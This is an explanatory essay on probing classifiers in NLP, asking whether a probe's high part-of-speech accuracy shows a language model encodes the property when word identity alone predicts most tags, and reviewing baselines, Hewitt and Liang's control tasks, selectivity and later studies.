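# Does a probe's high accuracy show that a linguistic property is encoded, when word identity alone can carry it?

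## Probes, words and part-of-speech tags

A probe, or probing classifier, is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a text from the internal vectors of a neural network. In work on language the property is usually grammatical, and part of speech (noun, verb, adjective and so on) is the standard example. A language model learns from plain text, largely by predicting words, without anyone writing grammar into it, and the result is millions or billions of unlabelled numbers. Most words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a classifier that can merely recognise the word will usually get the answer right. Recovering nouns and verbs from the network's numbers therefore does not by itself show that the network has acquired those categories.

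### From a sentence to a score

A language model processes a sentence through a series of layers. Before the first layer, it looks up a fixed vector for each word. Each layer then takes the current vectors, mixes in information from the surrounding words, and outputs a new vector for each word. This new vector is the word's representation at that layer. A word such as *walk* therefore has one representation per layer, and these differ from sentence to sentence.

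In *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, Belinkov (2021) writes $f_l(x)$ for the representation that a network $f$ computes from an input $x$ at layer $l$. The probe is a second function, $g$, which predicts the property from $f_l(x)$. The network is first trained on its own task. The researcher then freezes it and trains only $g$, on sentences in which every word is labeled with the correct answer.

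The simplest probe in common use is linear:

$$\hat{y} = \operatorname{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Here $h$ is the representation, $A$ is a table of weights with one row per tag, and $b$ is one extra number per tag. Multiplying $h$ by $A$ and adding $b$ gives each tag a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the probe predicts the tag with the highest probability. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ in small steps to raise the probability of the correct tags. The probe's accuracy is the share of words it tags correctly in held-out sentences, which are not used in training.

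Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict part-of-speech tags from ELMo, a 2018 language model, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, the paper at the centre of the dispute. They used 39,832 training sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper English in which every word and punctuation mark has one of 45 tags. A linear probe on ELMo's first layer tagged 97.2 per cent of held-out words correctly, and a larger probe with an intermediate layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 per cent.

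The method has hardly changed since ELMo. Iyer and Shani (2026), in *Every Part Has Its Role*, trained linear probes at nine depths of Llama-3-8B to tell nouns, verbs and adjectives apart, in order to find out how further training on new text had changed the model. After that training, probe accuracy at the last layer was about 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points higher, and most of the rise also appeared when the new text was just ordinary sentences repeated.

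### Types, tokens and tags

"Word" can mean a word type, which is the abstract word listed in a dictionary, or a word token, which is one occurrence of that word in a text. *The dog saw the tree* has five tokens but only four types, because *the* occurs twice. A token's word identity is its type. A fact about a token is type-level if it depends only on the type and not on the sentence around it.

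(Engineers also say "token" for the fragments into which a language model cuts its input, which are often shorter than a word. Probing studies have to get from fragments back to words somehow. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, let the first fragment stand for the whole word, while Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, averaged all the fragments.)

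A part-of-speech tag applies to a token, a single occurrence of a word, so the same word can take different tags. *Walk* is a verb in *they walk home* and a noun in *a long walk*, and only the rest of the sentence shows which. How many tags a word can take depends on how fine-grained the tagset is. Universal Dependencies uses 17 parts of speech, while the Penn Treebank has 45 tags and separates the bare verb in *to walk* from the present tense in *they walk*. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) list six Penn tags for *back*: adjective in *a back seat*, noun in *in the back*, particle in *buy back debt*, adverb in *back then*, and two tags for different verb forms.

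### How far the word alone goes

Tagging mostly doesn't depend on context, despite examples like *back*. A simple lookup finds each word type's most frequent tag in a tagged text, then gives that tag to every token of the type, ignoring the rest of the sentence. Jurafsky and Martin put its accuracy at about 92 per cent on *Wall Street Journal* text. An earlier draft of the chapter, in their *Speech and Language Processing* (2019), gives the exact figure as 92.34 per cent. The best taggers reach about 97 per cent, roughly the same as human annotators.

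The score of 92 per cent is surprising for a method that ignores context, because the same textbook reports that more than half of all tokens belong to word types that can take more than one tag. In the *Wall Street Journal* corpus, 86 per cent of word types only ever take one tag, but the other 14 per cent include many of the most common words in English, so 55 per cent of tokens belong to an ambiguous type. In the Brown corpus, which draws on many genres and not only on financial news, the share is 67 per cent.

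Because an ambiguous type is seldom evenly ambiguous. *A* can be the name of a letter, and hardly ever is. The size of the effect follows from the figures: even if the lookup got every one of the unambiguous 45 per cent right, it would still need about 47 of the remaining 55 to reach 92, so it must be right on at least 85 per cent or so of the tokens whose type is ambiguous. (This is rough, since the ambiguity count covers the whole corpus and the accuracy only its test sections.)

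The same is true in languages other than English. Pimentel and colleagues measured uncertainty about a token's part-of-speech tag in eleven languages, using bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For English, with 16 tags, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits. A classifier given only a fastText vector, which is the same for a word in every sentence, reduced this to 0.39 bits, so the word alone removed 89 per cent of the uncertainty. The smallest reduction was about 72 per cent, for Marathi, which had only 2,997 tokens of training text. Pimentel and colleagues commented that part-of-speech labelling is not a very informative probing task.

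The lookup uses only the word and scores 92, nearly all of a good tagger's 97. But it makes about eight errors in a hundred and a good tagger makes about three, so something other than the lookup removes more than half of the errors. Context need not account for all of that reduction. The lookup has no entry for a word that never appeared in training, and an ending such as *-ly* often indicates the part of speech of such a word, whatever sentence it is in.

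### A toy corpus

A made-up corpus keeps the arithmetic in view. It is purely an illustration: 100 tokens, four word types and two tags.

| Word type | Tokens | As noun | As verb | Usual tag | Correct by lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 30 | 30 | 0 | noun | 30 |
| tree | 20 | 20 | 0 | noun | 20 |
| eat | 30 | 0 | 30 | verb | 30 |
| walk | 20 | 8 | 12 | verb | 12 |
| All | 100 | 58 | 42 | | 92 |

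Answering "noun" every time would score 58 per cent on the toy corpus. Looking up each word's usual tag, without using context, scores 92 per cent, and the eight errors are the eight noun uses of *walk*. *Walk* is the only word whose tag depends on the sentence, and the lookup tags it correctly 60 per cent of the time. Real English has many more ambiguous words, some 7,000 types in the *Wall Street Journal* corpus alone, but the lookup's overall score is the same.

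A linear probe can learn this lookup even if the representation contains no grammatical information. Suppose the representation only identifies the word, using four numbers, one for each type, with a 1 for the current word and 0 for the other three. Multiplying $A$ by this vector picks out a single column of $A$, so the probe has separate scores for every word, which it learns from the labelled examples. For *dog*, the noun score rises far above the verb score. For *walk*, with 12 verbs and 8 nouns, training settles on a verb score that is higher by $\ln(12/8)$, about 0.41, which the softmax turns into 60 per cent verb and 40 per cent noun. The probe predicts the likelier tag, so it labels all twenty cases of *walk* as verbs and scores 92. It learned the tags entirely from the labelled examples, since the four numbers contain no information about nouns or verbs.

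Testing on held-out sentences does not stop a probe from scoring well by memorising a tag for each word. It can expose a probe that has memorised whole sentences, but held-out sentences consist largely of the same words as the training sentences, so the probe can still give *dog* the tag it memorised in training.

A real network's representations hold much more than a word's identity, but a probe can often recover that identity from them. Aduah and Meyer warn that a probe could learn to map the vector for *walk* to "verb" from the word type alone, ignoring its role in the sentence. This is still possible in current models. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear classifiers to identify the input token (a word or part of a word) from its representation in models such as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The classifiers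 were highly accurate in the earliest layers.

### What "encoded" could mean

Probing usually rests on the premise that high accuracy relative to some baseline implies that the representation encoded the property and the probe found it, according to *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a Stanford NLP Group blog post that accompanied Hewitt and Liang's paper. The post explains that an experiment can test only a narrower claim. The representation must have features that predict the property, and a stated family of functions, such as linear ones, must be able to use them after a stated kind of training on stated data. The predictions must also hold up on held-out examples and be better than those from a baseline representation. The toy vector that encodes only the word's identity meets all of these conditions except perhaps the last, and whether it meets that one depends entirely on which baseline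 the researcher picks.

People still infer directly from a probe's high accuracy that a property is encoded, though they take more precautions than before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, says that when a probe does well on the real tags and much worse on random ones, it succeeds because the representation "genuinely encodes" the property.

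Part of the difficulty is the vocabulary. Belinkov found the literature using good probe results as evidence for the quality of a representation, for the readability of information in it, or for its extractability or usability, often without defining any of these. At least four claims can hide behind "the representation encodes part of speech":

- The information is present at all: some probe, however large and however long its training, could predict the tag better with the representation than without it.
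- The information is easy to read out: a simple probe, usually a linear one, can predict the tag after a modest amount of training.
- The representation holds more than the word explains: it improves the prediction of the tag even for a probe that already has the word's identity.
- The model uses the information: the network's own output depends on it.

For the toy vector, the first two claims are true. The vector contains the tag to the extent that the word determines it, and a linear probe recovers the tag with 92 per cent accuracy. The third claim is false, since the vector contains only the word's identity. The fourth is about the network that produced the vector, and the probe's accuracy is not evidence for or against it.

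## The case that beating a baseline shows encoding

Language models are trained on plain text without part-of-speech tags, yet a simple classifier can predict the tags from a model's vectors, even in sentences it wasn't trained on. The obvious explanation is that the model learned the categories during its own training, since the classifier is too simple to have learned English grammar by itself. Most early probing studies rest on this argument. But the classifier could also succeed if the vectors only preserved the identity of each word, so people who make the argument usually add a baseline. They train the same classifier on something simpler and count only the difference in score as evidence.

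### Probes as thermometers

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) worked on images rather than language. They attached a linear classifier to each layer of a network and compared these probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once. Training a probe doesn't change the network's weights, just as a thermometer shouldn't heat the room.

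In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last layer they measured. The deeper layers can't hold more information about the photograph than the shallower ones, because each layer works only from the output of the layer before. Information theory states this limit as the data processing inequality. If $Y$ depends on $X$, and $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

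$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. What improves with depth is how easily a linear classifier can get at the answer. On this account, a high reading means that a property has become easy to read out. The information itself was in the pixels all along, just as the information about a word's tag is in the plain sentence.

A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline for comparison. Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before training and found that its random layers already cut the probe's error from 8 per cent to 2.

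### From images to language

In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) trained networks to translate, froze them, and trained a classifier to predict tags from their vectors, using its accuracy as a proxy for the vectors' quality. Across five language pairs, vectors from the first layer generally gave better tagging than the word vectors fed into it, which they attributed to the context that the layer adds. They also trained a network on the same Arabic text to copy sentences instead of translating them. It copied almost perfectly, but its vectors were worse for tagging than those of the translation networks. This is good evidence for the argument because it suggests that a network's training task affects how well a probe can find the tags.

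Other studies probed a single vector for a whole sentence. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) say in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector* that if a classifier can tell the tense of the main verb from that vector, the network is "storing readable tense information" in it. They tried to stop the probe from relying on word identity by using different main verb forms in the training and test sentences. But a plain average of fixed word vectors still scored 89.1 per cent on tense, while translation networks of their best design scored between 89.5 and 90.5. This is because the verbs in a sentence tend to share a tense. In 95.2 per cent of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so the probe could use the other verbs.

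Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) stated the inference most plainly in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*. They wrote that if a simple model can predict linguistic information about a word from its vector alone, "we can reasonably conclude" that the vector encodes that information. They built seventeen tasks and trained linear probes on ELMo, BERT (another 2018 language model) and several others.

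### A hypothesis that an experiment can test

Researchers would like to establish the broad hypothesis that a network, in the words of the Stanford NLP Group post, "unsupervisedly developed a notion" of a property and encodes that property to do its own task better. No probe tests this directly. An experiment can test the post's narrower claim that a function from a stated family, trained in a stated way, predicts the property from the representation on held-out examples better than a baseline does.

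A representation can satisfy all five parts even if the broad hypothesis is false. The list doesn't require the network to use the features to do its own task better. It also doesn't require a "notion" of the property, because a feature can predict a property without being a feature of that property. A word's identity, for example, predicts its part of speech very well. The result is also relative to one family of functions, one training set and one baseline, and may not hold if any of them changes.

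The fifth part, beating a baseline, matters most. The post points out that nobody says a camera has learned to classify images just because a network can learn to classify its photographs. Given a strong enough family of functions, the photographs satisfy the first four parts. Only a comparison with something simpler could show whether the camera had contributed anything.

A probe's failure to beat a baseline is weaker evidence than its success. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a language model has already seen the questions in a benchmark, credits Belinkov's review for the consensus that a probe's score can't be interpreted without a stated control to compare it with, and that a probe's failure does little to show that the property is missing. Liu and colleagues' linear probe scored only 29 out of 100 at spotting grammatical errors from ELMo's vectors, but a probe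 with one intermediate layer of 1,024 units scored 47 on the same task, so the low score was partly due to the linear probe itself.

### What each baseline controls for

The simplest baseline always predicts the most common label, so it controls only for uneven label frequencies. It scores 58 per cent on the toy corpus. A vector that encodes only word identity beats it by 34 points, even though it contains no grammatical information.

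A non-contextual embedding is a harder test, because it gives the probe one fixed vector per word type. Anything above its score should come from the sentence. With GloVe, a standard set of such vectors, Liu and colleagues' linear probe tagged 90.5 per cent of Penn Treebank words correctly, compared with 97.3 per cent with ELMo and 97.0 per cent with BERT. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) found much the same on another collection of text, using F1, a measure that combines missed labels with wrong ones. ELMo's own word vectors, before any context is added, scored 90.4, and the full model scored 96.7. They attribute the small size of this 6.3-point gain to how well the word alone predicts the tag, but it closes about two thirds of the gap between the word vectors' score and a perfect one.

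The size of the gain depends on which word vectors serve as the baseline. GloVe scored 85.7 in the same study, so using it instead of ELMo's own word vectors would raise ELMo's gain from 6.3 points to 11. The extra 4.7 points would look like a benefit of context, but they come from a better description of the word. ELMo builds its word vectors from spelling, so they can reflect endings such as *-ly*.

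An untrained contextualiser is a stricter baseline because it also mixes word vectors across the sentence, using random weights. It controls for what the network's design contributes without learning, which can be a lot. If a random layer blends the vector for *a* into the vector for *walk*, a probe with enough labelled examples can learn that this blend goes with "noun", even though the layer has learned no grammar. Tenney and colleagues replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random matrices. This version still did significantly better than the word vectors alone, and the learned weights accounted for a little over 70 per cent of ELMo's total improvement across their tasks. When they gave a probe on plain word vectors direct access to one neighbour on each side, it closed 72 per cent of the gap to the full model on average, so much of what context contributes is the identity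 of neighbouring words.

"Untrained" baselines differ in how much of the network is random. Tenney and colleagues kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them, so comparing the full model with their baseline isolates what it learned about combining words. Comparing it with a fully random network measures the effect of all the training, including the training of the word vectors.

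### Untrained networks that tag well

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) reports the results that most complicate the argument from baselines. Zhang and Bowman trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a running state forward, on four tasks: predicting words, translating English into German, generating the neighbouring sentence, and copying the input. All the training text came from the same news collections, in amounts from 1 million to 63 million sentences. They also used an untrained LSTM with fully random weights.

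They then trained probes with 1,000 intermediate units to predict the 45 Penn Treebank tags, using all the labelled sentences, 10 per cent of them, or 1 per cent of them. The table gives the percentage of words tagged correctly. Its trained columns show the best score from a bidirectional language model, which reads the sentence in both directions and was the strongest of the trained networks.

| Labelled data for the probe | Each word's usual tag | Random word vectors | Trained word vectors | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Trained LSTM |
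|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 88.3 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 79.5 | 89.7 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

When the probe was trained on all the labelled data, the untrained LSTM came within about 3 points of the best trained one. Random word vectors matched a lookup of each word's most common tag, which is all a probe can learn from them. The untrained LSTM scored 3.6 points higher than the random word vectors because it mixes in information from neighbouring words.

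With 1 per cent of the labelled data, the trained LSTM lost only about 2 points, while the untrained one lost 19 and fell below the lookup. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network was memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their tags, which takes many examples. To check, they trained classifiers to use the vector at one position to identify the word at another, such as two places earlier. The classifiers chose among about 1,000 words of medium frequency, and they were more accurate with vectors from the untrained networks than with those from any trained network. Zhang and Bowman concluded that the trained networks capture syntactic features beyond word identity, because they tag better even though neighbouring words are harder to recover from their vectors.

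The drop in the untrained network's score is strong evidence that training makes tags easier to learn, but weaker evidence that training teaches the network to use context. At 1 per cent of the data, trained word vectors scored 89.7 without any context, which covers 15 of the 20 points between the untrained LSTM and the trained one. Presumably training had placed similar words near each other, and this knowledge about word types let a probe that had seen a few hundred nouns recognise others it had never seen labelled. Only the last 5 points, up to the trained LSTM's 94.8, require information from the rest of the sentence.

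The word-identity test also has a gap. Zhang and Bowman tested for the neighbouring words, not the word that the vector stands for, and the lookup gets its 90 per cent from the word itself. Their test also only ranks the networks. A trained network can preserve words less well than a random one and still preserve enough of them for a probe to use.

### When the scores tie

On the subtraction view, a trained network that scores the same as its baseline has learned nothing about the property. Sometimes that seems right. In one of the tasks set by Conneau and colleagues, the probe had to detect whether someone had replaced a noun or verb in the sentence with another word. An untrained network scored 73.3 per cent, and the best of the trained networks with the same design scored 73.6. The score also stayed mostly flat while the translation networks were training, so the probe was using information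 that was already present before training.

But two probes can also reach the same score in different ways. A probe on an untrained network can memorise words and their neighbours, while a probe on a trained network uses something closer to a category. Hewitt and Liang favoured this explanation for a near-tie between ELMo's second layer and an untrained baseline. Such ties are likely in part-of-speech tagging because a lookup scores about 90% and the best taggers reach about 97%, so methods can differ by only a few points. Subtracting the baseline's score can fail even without a tie, since a representation may score below its baseline and still hold information that the baseline lacks.

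A difference between two accuracies can't separate these cases, because it doesn't show how each probe reached its accuracy. Zhang and Bowman could separate them because they also measured how much labelled data each probe needed. Even this doesn't show how much the probe on the trained network relied on memorised words when it scored 97.

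## The case for control tasks and selective probes

Comparing a representation with a baseline doesn't show how a probe reached its accuracy, so Hewitt and Liang proposed testing the probe as well. They train two identical probes on the same vectors, one to predict the real tags and the other to predict labels assigned to words at random. Grammar doesn't help predict a random label, so the second probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their labels. If it does well, the first probe could have learned the tags in the same way.

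Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials. If a representation preserves the whole sentence, a large enough probe with enough labelled examples can learn any task that is learnable from the sentence. Likewise, a classifier trained on enough labelled photographs from the camera in the Stanford NLP Group post could learn even an arbitrary rule, such as one that puts poodles and tabbies in group 1 and terriers and Siamese cats in group 2. The camera doesn't contain that rule, so the classifier would have to learn it from the labels.

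The post also describes how a probe that memorises words can hide a gap in what a network has learned. Its toy language has three parts of speech, but the network's representation has only two symbols, so one symbol covers two parts of speech. A probe given only the symbols can't separate those two, which correctly shows that the network doesn't distinguish them. Real vectors usually identify the word as well, so a probe can memorise which words belong to which part of speech. Its score then rises even though the network still doesn't distinguish the two.

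### A random label for every word

Hewitt and Liang call the test with random labels a control task. For part-of-speech tagging, they built it from the same sentences and the same 45 tags:

1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. Draw one tag at random for each type, independently of all the others. Common tags get a higher chance, in proportion to their frequency in the real data, so that guessing is about as easy as before.
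3. Replace the real tag of every token with the tag drawn for its type, whatever the sentence.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the new labels and test it on held-out sentences.

If *walk* draws "adverb", it is an adverb in *they walk home* and in *a long walk*. The probe can learn the labels because they stay the same for each word, but no language model can have learned them beforehand because they are random. The measure that Hewitt and Liang take from this is selectivity:

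$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real tags} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Even a perfect memory can't score 100 per cent on the control task, because some held-out words never appear in the training sentences. If $s$ is the share of held-out tokens whose type appears in training, and $c$ is the chance of guessing the label of any other token, the highest possible accuracy is

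$$s + (1 - s)\,c$$

For example, if 97 per cent of the tokens belong to word types seen in training and the probe guesses the rest correctly one time in eight, the ceiling on control task accuracy is about 97.4 per cent. A corpus with many rare words has a lower ceiling, which raises selectivity regardless of what the representation contains.

In the toy corpus of *dog*, *tree*, *eat* and *walk*, the representation contains only word identity. If the draw makes *dog* and *walk* verbs, and *tree* and *eat* nouns, a linear probe on the four-number vectors gets every control label right, because *walk* is now always a verb. On the real tags it scores 92, so its selectivity is −8. Selectivity can be negative when a probe recognises words easily and the real task also depends on context.

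Hewitt and Liang's second control task is for dependency edges, which link each word to its head, the word it depends on grammatically. In *the dog saw the tree*, the head of *dog* is *saw*. The probe receives the vectors of the whole sentence and picks a head for each word. The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three rules, with equal probability: always attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word of the sentence. These rules work for sentences of any length, whereas a fixed random position might not exist in a shorter sentence.

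### What the probes scored on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on ELMo's first layer, using the Penn Treebank. The table gives the percentage of words labelled correctly and the selectivity they reported. Subtracting the rounded scores sometimes gives a result that is 0.1 away from the reported selectivity.

| Tagging probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
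| One intermediate layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two intermediate layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One intermediate layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two intermediate layers, 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The five probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real tags, but their accuracy on the control task differs by up to 22 points. Moving from the linear probe to one with 1,000 intermediate units raises tagging accuracy by 0.1 points and control accuracy by 21.6 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain in tagging may come from the larger probe's capacity rather than from anything in ELMo.

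ELMo's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so a linear probe for 45 tags has about 46,000 weights. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has more than a million weights, and one with 10 units has fewer than 11,000. But cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers tagging accuracy by only 0.1 points, so most of the larger probe's capacity was unnecessary for tagging. This is the best evidence in the paper that ELMo's vectors are organised by part of speech, because a rule that covers many nouns takes far fewer weights than a separate entry for each noun.

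Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised the real tags, but doesn't prove that it did. A linear probe can memorise too, since it gets 71 per cent of the random labels right.

Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten with an intermediate layer to see whether the two kinds make different mistakes. The larger probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns, as in *rental equipment*, where the treebank tags *rental* as an adjective. But they often tagged words in names, such as *Systems* in *Environmental Systems Co.*, as plural proper nouns, when the treebank tags them as singular. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the larger probes detected "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them into a distinction that ELMo itself may not make. This is plausible, but they didn't test it further.

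### How to make a probe more selective

Hewitt and Liang tried several ways of restricting a probe. Three could raise selectivity on tagging with little loss of accuracy, though each only in a narrow range of settings: using fewer intermediate units, training on fewer sentences, and applying weight decay, which penalises large weights. Training on fewer sentences also greatly reduced accuracy on dependency edges. Stopping training early had little effect on tagging.

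Dropout, the most popular method, randomly switches off parts of a probe during training. It did not make the larger tagging probes more selective. With 40 per cent dropout, the selectivity of the probe with two intermediate layers fell from 4.2 to 3.4. This makes sense, because researchers use dropout to prevent overfitting, where a model does well in training and badly on new examples. A memorised list of words and labels works just as well on new sentences that contain the same words, so there is little reason to expect dropout to remove it.

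The results for dependency edges are less clear. The bilinear probe, which is the counterpart of a linear probe here, scores every pair of words with a single table of weights.

| Dependency probe | Setting | Real heads | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear | 40% dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| Bilinear | weight decay | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
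| One intermediate layer | default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| One intermediate layer | 40% dropout | 93.8 | 93.1 | 0.7 |
| One intermediate layer | weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Two intermediate layers | default | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |
| Two intermediate layers | 40% dropout | 94.7 | 93.5 | 1.3 |
| Two intermediate layers | 50 units each | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

The paper's text gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but that is the figure with dropout. The correct figure is 6.6, which reduces the bilinear probe's lead over the default probe with one intermediate layer from 17.4 points to 7.3. The table also weakens the case against dropout, which barely helped the larger probes but made the bilinear probe the most selective of all.

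The most accurate dependency probe, at 94.7 per cent, is also one of the least selective. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe can't extract some of ELMo's information about sentence structure, so a larger probe is sometimes justified. Selectivity alone is therefore not enough to choose a probe.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used a different method to confirm that random labels require a larger probe. They started with a probe that had two intermediate layers of 1,000 units each and trained it with a method that removes unnecessary units. With vectors from ELMo's first layer, 55 and 35 units remained for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the control task. They also calculated how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors, including the bits needed to describe the probe.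 The real tags took 85 kilobits and the control labels took 470.

Voita and Titov also found that selectivity depends heavily on the probe's settings. On ELMo's context-independent word vectors, eight of the ten probe designs scored higher on random labels than on real tags. But all ten needed fewer bits for the real tags than for the random labels.

### Control accuracy also depends on the representation

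Hewitt and Liang write that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself." If this meant that control accuracy depended only on the probe, the same probe would score about the same on a control task with any representation. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this prediction on GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and on a copy with random weights.

They compared three ways of extracting part-of-speech tags: two ordinary probes, one linear and one with intermediate layers, and prompting. For prompting, they froze GPT-2, added 200 trainable vectors before its input, and trained those vectors to make the network itself predict the tag as its next word. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

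| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Control task, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Control task, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with intermediate layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

On the trained model, prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for the linear probe. By Hewitt and Liang's standard, it should therefore be the method most able to learn the task on its own. But on the random model it barely beats the 12.6 per cent scored by always guessing the most common tag, so it seems to learn very little on its own. Li and colleagues resolved this contradiction by rejecting the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Control accuracy was lower on the random model than on the trained one by 67 points for prompting,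 24 for the probe with intermediate layers and 13 for the linear probe.

Randomness doesn't always lower control accuracy. Hewitt and Liang also ran a linear probe on an untrained contextualiser fed with ELMo's trained word vectors. Their figures imply a control accuracy of 75.7 per cent, higher than the 71.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer. This result probably differs from Li and colleagues' because the baseline kept the trained word vectors, whereas Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2. Li and colleagues also trained each method for only one pass through the data, which leaves little time to memorise labels from unhelpful vectors. But both results show that control accuracy depends on the representation, which refutes the strong version of the premise.

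Hewitt and Liang can give up the strong version of their claim and keep the method. No representation contains the random labels in advance, and the GPT-2 experiment doesn't challenge that. The paper also explains that to solve the control task, a probe must identify the word from its vector and then produce the label it memorised for that word. How easily it can identify the word depends on the representation. Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as measuring a probe's ability to "decode a random function from the representation of interest", and the Stanford post defines selectivity for a given representation. On this reading, a control task measures the probe and the representation together, and prompting scores well because it is good at extracting whatever a trained model contains, including word identity.

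This reply is convincing, but it limits how selectivity can be used. Selectivity can fairly compare two probes on the same representation, because both have the same information about the word. But selectivity can also rise simply because words become harder to recognise, which makes it harder to compare two representations using the same probe, as Hewitt and Liang do with ELMo's layers.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear probes on BERT to predict inflection, such as whether a noun is plural or a verb is in the past tense. From the input to the last layer, selectivity rose from 34.8 to 60.9 points. Accuracy on the real task rose only from 93.4 to 95.1 per cent, so most of the increase in selectivity came from a fall in control accuracy, from 58.6 to 34.2 per cent. Reporting selectivity without the two accuracies would make it look as if the last layer contained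 far more grammar.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a representation that contains the tags and a probe that learns them. (Pimentel and colleagues reject this distinction.) If $T$ is the tag and $R$ the representation, the probe's average loss is

$$H(p, q) = H(T) - I(T;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

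where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag at the start, $I(T;R)$ is the information the representation gives about it, and $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$ is the distance between the true probabilities $p$ and the probe's predictions $q$. A low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that fits the true probabilities closely.

The equation is correct, but Zhu and Rudzicz then assume that the control labels are independent of the representation. This can't be true when each word type has a fixed label and the representation reveals the type. If it were true, no probe could do better than chance on the control task, but the linear probe on ELMo reached 71% accuracy.

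### Control tasks in later studies

Li and Subramani used control tasks on 25 models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. As with ELMo, linear probes were generally more selective than larger ones. For inflection, selectivity was mostly between 40 and 60 points, but for a word's dictionary form, such as *walk* for *walked*, it was close to zero. A probe that recognises *walked* can memorise the answer *walk* about as easily as a random label. Near-zero selectivity therefore doesn't mean the dictionary form is missing from the representation, and a control task is a poor test for any property that depends on the word alone.

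Aduah and Meyer built a control task for six African languages and tested seven models, using a probe with 50 intermediate units. Selectivity at each model's best layer ranged from 30.9 to 43.1 points for isiXhosa, from −0.8 to 7.6 for Igbo, and from about 10 to 28 for the other four languages. They conclude that the probes' performance reflects information encoded in the models rather than memorisation by the probe, and they attribute the low scores for Igbo to the small amount of related text in the models' training data.

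The scores don't closely follow the training data. AfriBERTa, whose training data included Igbo, had the lowest score for it, while XLM-R-base reached 6.0 without any Igbo. AfriBERTa's training data didn't include isiXhosa, but its score of 30.9 there was higher than any model's score in the other five languages. The ceiling on the control task may partly explain this high score. A single long word in isiXhosa often has the meaning of several English words, so more of the words in the test sentences are probably new to the probe. It can't have memorised random labels for those words, but it may still predict their real tags from prefixes and endings. If so, selectivity would be high for isiXhosa even in a model that encodes little about the language. Comparing models within one language avoids this problem. For example, Nguni-XLMR, which its developers adapted to isiXhosa and three related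 languages, had the highest score for isiXhosa.

Control tasks are also hard to apply beyond single words. Aduah and Meyer didn't use them when probing for names of people and places, because a name can span several words, or for the topic of a news article, because a topic belongs to the whole text. They used baselines with random weights for both tasks instead.

Some recent work uses "control task" for a different test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to "inputs", without requiring the same word to keep the same label. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, gives each question in a test set a random answer from A to D and then calculates selectivity. If the probe is tested on questions it didn't see in training, it can't have memorised their labels, so it can only guess. Its control accuracy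 should be about 25 per cent whatever the probe's size, and its selectivity is then just its accuracy on the real task minus about 25 percentage points.

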